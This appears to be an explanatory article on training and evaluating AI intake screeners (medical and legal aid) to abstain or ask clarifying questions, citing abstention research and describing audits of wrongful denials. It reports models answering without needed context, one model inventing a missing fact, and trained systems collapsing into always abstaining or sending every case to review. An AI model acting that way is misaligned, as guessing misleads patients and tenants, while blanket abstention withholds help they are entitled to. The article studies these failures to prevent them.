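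The rates in the middle column also look better than they should, because in 250 of the 861 conversations the patient had given enough information that a direct answer could not count as an error. Without those 250 conversations, the rates under the ordinary prompt would be about 29% for GPT-5.4 and 63% for DeepSeek R1.

When a message with missing information sounded harmless, the models answered without asking for the missing context in 73–96% of cases. For example, when a patient wrote about recurrent hand tremors and gave no context, Grok 3 replied with a detailed list of possible causes and interim advice. The models failed less often when the message contained a sign of danger, giving advice without the necessary urgency in 5–36% of cases. They seem to react to alarming words more than to missing information. A tenant who mentions a problem with the landlord, but not the court date,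 would also sound harmless.

The cautious prompt helped every model and had no visible drawback in the health conversations. When patients had given enough information, the models asked for more or urged them to seek care in 3.5% of cases with either prompt. On the exam questions, Grok 3 improved greatly but became less accurate when a right option was present, while the other four models lost about one percentage point of accuracy on average.

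Two features of the study could have affected the rates. The ordinary prompt asked for a "clear, direct" response, which discourages questions. GPT-5.4, which scored best on the health conversations, also judged the open-ended answers, including its own. Claude Opus 4.7 judged them too, and the two models agreed fairly well on which answers came too soon.

All these models are older than the best ones now available. The problem also affects models that read medical images. The Decoder's *AI chatbots reading X-rays can be dangerously confident even when they're wrong* describes RadLE 2.0, which tests whether such models leave the diagnosis to a person when they should. Many gave wrong findings with full confidence.

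### Why ordinary scoring rewards guessing

Most exams and benchmarks give one point for a right answer and nothing for a wrong answer or a blank. A model that is only 5% sure of its answer can expect 0.05 points from guessing and none from abstaining, so guessing is always the better strategy. The same holds for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and learns to repeat whatever earned a reward. *Training Language Models to Fail Gracefully* (Arora, Liu and colleagues, 2026) points out that when only success is rewarded, an attempt that will probably fail always has a higher expected reward than a safe fallback.

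Kalai and colleagues proposed a remedy in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). The examiner chooses a confidence threshold t and tells the model. A right answer earns 1, abstaining earns 0 and a wrong answer loses t / (1 − t). If the model's chance of being right is p, its expected score for answering is

p − (1 − p) × t / (1 − t) = (p − t) / (1 − t)

Answering has a positive expected score only when the model's confidence, p, exceeds the threshold, t. At t = 0.75, a wrong answer loses 3 points, and a model that is 80% sure gains an average of 0.2 points by answering. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses 9 points, and the same model should abstain because answering would lose it an average of 1 point.

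### Why a screener needs two penalties

A single threshold penalizes every wrong answer equally. If a model gives a tenant a 20% chance of qualifying, its confidence that the tenant doesn't qualify is 80%, so at t = 0.75 the scoring rule rewards it for rejecting. But with the losses in the tenant example, rejecting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 20 = 4, compared with 0.5 for abstaining.

Raising the threshold doesn't solve the problem. In the tenant example, a screener should reject only if it is more than 97.5% sure that the tenant doesn't qualify, but it should accept once it is more than 50% sure that the tenant does. At t = 0.975 for both decisions, it would abstain on a tenant with a 90% chance of qualifying, who should go straight to an interview. The training score therefore needs a separate penalty for each error. The losses already contain those penalties, and a formula converts them:

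score = 1 − loss / cost of abstaining

| Outcome | Loss | Score |
|---|---|---|
| Right decision | 0 | 1 |
| Abstention | 0.5 | 0 |
| Wrong acceptance | 1 | −1 |
| Wrong denial | 20 | −39 |

Rejecting the tenant with a 20% chance now has an expected score of 0.8 − 0.2 × 39 = −7. Accepting scores −0.6 and abstaining scores 0, so abstaining is the best choice. In the tenant example, each question to the applicant has a penalty of 0.1, so it lowers the score by 0.2.

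This works only if the developer knows the right decision for each training case. A program's old files don't show the right decision for the people it turned away, and the penalty of 39 depends on those people. The training cases also need a realistic mix. If half the training cases qualify but only 5% of real applicants do, the model will learn the wrong probabilities however carefully the developer sets the penalties.

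### What reinforcement learning does to abstention

*AbstentionBench* (Kirichenko, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2025) examined how training that rewards only correct answers affects abstention. It combines 20 datasets with more than 35,000 questions that have no definite answer, for example because a fact is missing or the question rests on a false premise. Two models trained for step-by-step reasoning abstained when they should have 24% less often, on average, than the ordinary versions of the same models, even on the mathematics and science questions for which they had special training.

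Giving a reasoning model a larger reasoning budget raised its accuracy on answerable questions, but its abstention stayed the same or got worse. The reasoning often included doubts that the final answer did not reflect. In one case, the model made up the missing fact and used it to solve the problem.

Kirichenko and colleagues also tested one open model at successive stages of its training. Training on example answers and people's preferences improved abstention on most kinds of question, but not on those that lacked necessary context. Reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers then reduced abstention. The researchers suspect that the training examples contained too few incomplete questions. A screener receives incomplete cases every day, so a developer who adapts a model for intake should include many in the training data.

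These models date from 2025 or earlier, but newer ones show the same weakness. *Rewarding Efficient Reasoning Improves Abstention on Underspecified Tasks in Reasoning Models* (Tsvilodub, Höth and colleagues, September 2026) compared reasoning models from six families with people. The 83 people in the analysis spent about as long on unanswerable questions as on answerable ones, whereas the models tended to write more on the unanswerable ones. The models usually identified the missing information within the first quarter of their reasoning but kept going, and they abstained less reliably than people did.

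Tsvilodub and colleagues therefore rewarded models for the right final response and penalised any reasoning after they had established whether a crucial fact was missing. In four small models, this improved abstention by 14.7% on average and cut reasoning length by 44%, while the models kept their ability to answer. A screener trained this way would make fewer errors and cost less to run. However, the researchers counted both "I don't know" and a clarifying question as abstaining, so the method doesn't teach a model which to choose.

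A model rewarded for abstaining may stop deciding altogether. Arora and colleagues gave a reward of 1 for success, c for a safe fallback and 0 for an error. This is the threshold scoring rule on a different scale. Subtracting c from each reward and dividing by 1 − c gives 1, 0 and −c / (1 − c), so c corresponds to t.

A small neural network was trained to either reach the goal of a maze or retreat to a safe square. With c at 0.4, standard methods produced a network that always retreated. Early in training the network seldom reached the goal, so retreating earned more reward than trying to reach it. Once the network nearly always retreated, it made too few attempts at the goal to learn from them. With one standard method, the network ended up always retreating at every value of c from 0.3 upwards, while at 0.1 it stopped retreating entirely.

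A screener is especially vulnerable to this problem. A penalty of 39 for a wrong denial corresponds to c = 0.975 for rejections, far beyond the point at which the maze network stopped answering. Training with this penalty could produce a screener that avoids wrong denials by sending every case to the review queue.

To prevent the collapse, Arora and colleagues changed what the training maximises. If P(success) and P(error) are the probabilities of each outcome on a task, the new objective is

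(1 − c) × log P(success) + c × log(1 − P(error))

The logarithm falls steeply as the chance of success approaches zero, so training still gives a model that always abstains a strong incentive to try answering again. On problems from a difficult mathematics competition, the most cautious version, with c at 0.8, reduced the error rate from 79.1% to 8.9%. Its success rate was only 3.1 percentage points lower than that of a model trained solely to get answers right.

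That is a large improvement, but the model still answers more often than a threshold of 80% would justify. The published rates imply that at most two-thirds of its answers were right. The new objective is part of the reason. If a model can't tell its good attempts at a problem from its bad ones and has a 50% chance of success, the objective is highest when it answers 40% of the time, whereas under the scoring rule it should always abstain. A screener trained this way would also need a fixed check, so that whether an applicant is refused doesn't depend on chance.

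The developer can train a single model at several levels of caution. A sentence at the end of each problem specified the level. A legal aid program could use such a sentence to make its screener more careful when a tenant has a deadline, provided the program tests the sentence's effect.

Training may not be the only way to make a model abstain or ask when it should. *Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) describes a method that works without retraining. It reads a signal inside the model that indicates whether a question is answerable, and a separate program uses that signal to make the model abstain or ask. In tests on four open models of moderate size, the signal picked out underspecified requests far more precisely than chance, and the method's results came close to those of a system that knew the true labels. The method requires access to the model's internals, which rules out most commercial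 models.

### Teaching a model what to ask

A model can learn to ask more questions without asking better ones. ALFA, a 2025 method from some of the researchers behind MediQ, addresses this by dividing question quality into separate attributes, such as clarity and relevance. It takes real follow-up questions from medical conversations and generates versions of each that are better or worse in one attribute. The model then trains on pairs of these versions and learns to prefer the better one. For a tenant, one pair might contrast "Did you get papers from a court?" with "Can you tell me more about your situation?", where the first is better because its answer would settle more.

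The usual way of collecting people's preferences also discourages models from asking questions. Someone comparing two replies to "My landlord says I have to be out by Friday" may well prefer a definite answer to a question about court papers, because the benefit of the question only appears later. In *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions*, Zhang, Knox and Choi (2024) use a model to simulate the later turns. For each thing the user might have meant, the model generates the user's answer to the question and the final reply, and the method rewards questions that lead to good final replies. This reward is close to the value of information, because it depends on how much the question improves the decisions that follow.

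However, the simulated user always answers. If no applicants give up during training, the model learns that asking questions has almost no downside. A developer could have some simulated applicants leave after each question, at rates taken from the program's own records, and score those cases by the outcome the fallback gives the applicant.

The most common side effect of training a model to ask questions is that it asks too many. REVOIR's household tests showed that a model fine-tuned this way can ask far more questions and still satisfy fewer preferences. A high question rate is therefore weak evidence of success, and a buyer also needs to know how often the model asks when the file is already complete.

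A test set for a screener should therefore contain complete cases, cases that can be decided despite gaps, and cases that lack a decisive fact, in about the proportions the program receives. The developer can then count both needless questions and missed ones. As Qwen's results show, it is also useful to compare the model's questions with random ones. If random questions lead to equally good decisions, a short fixed form would be enough, and it would cost less and be more predictable.

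### Checking the people the screener turned away

Good test scores don't show how a screener treats real applicants. Ordinary records don't either, because people it wrongly denies seldom reappear in them. For example, if a screener rejects most tenants with casual work, although many qualify, the program's files will contain few qualified casual workers. If a developer retrains the screener on those files, the next version will repeat the mistake with more confidence.

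A program can break this circle by interviewing a random sample of the people the screener would have denied. It should draw the sample before it sends any refusals, and book those applicants an interview like anyone else's. If it waits months, it will miss people who have moved or lost their phone, and a tenant who lost their home after a wrong denial is likely to be among them.

Suppose the screener would deny 6,000 applicants a year. The program interviews 300 of them, chosen at random, and finds that 12, or 4%, qualify. This suggests about 240 wrong denials a year, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 140 to 410. In the tenant example, rejection makes sense only for people with less than a 2.5% chance of qualifying, so an average of 4% is a strong sign that the screener denies too many. Counting each wasted interview as a loss of 1, the 288 wasted interviews add a loss of 288, and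 the 12 successful ones prevent a loss of 240. The audit therefore adds a net loss of 48, which is less than a sixth of a wasted interview for each person in the sample.

The program can learn more from the same number of interviews if it samples risky denials more heavily, but then it has to weight the results by group size. Suppose 500 of the 6,000 denials are default rejections and the other 5,500 rest on a known fact. The program interviews 50 people from each group and finds ten qualified applicants among the default rejections and one among the others. The weighted estimate is 100 wrong denials in the first group and 110 in the second, or 210 in total. Without weighting, 11 qualified applicants in 100 interviews would give an estimate of 660. The estimate of 110 is based on one applicant, so the program would need a larger sample before relying on it.

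An auditor who only rereads the file will miss many of these errors. The auditor can use the file to check whether the screener misread an address, but not whether a tenant who left the income question blank was eligible, because the auditor lacks the same information the screener did. To check a default rejection, somebody has to talk to the applicant. The interviewer shouldn't know that the screener recommended denial, since people tend to follow a machine's verdict.

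Before the audit starts, the program should set the rate of wrong denials, among all applicants or within one group, at which it will stop automatic refusals. Otherwise managers may explain away an unwelcome result. The program can also use the audited cases in the next round of training, with the same weights as in the estimate, because they supply outcomes that the old files lack, including those of casual workers the screener would have turned away. The program should repeat the audit whenever it changes the model or the prompt.
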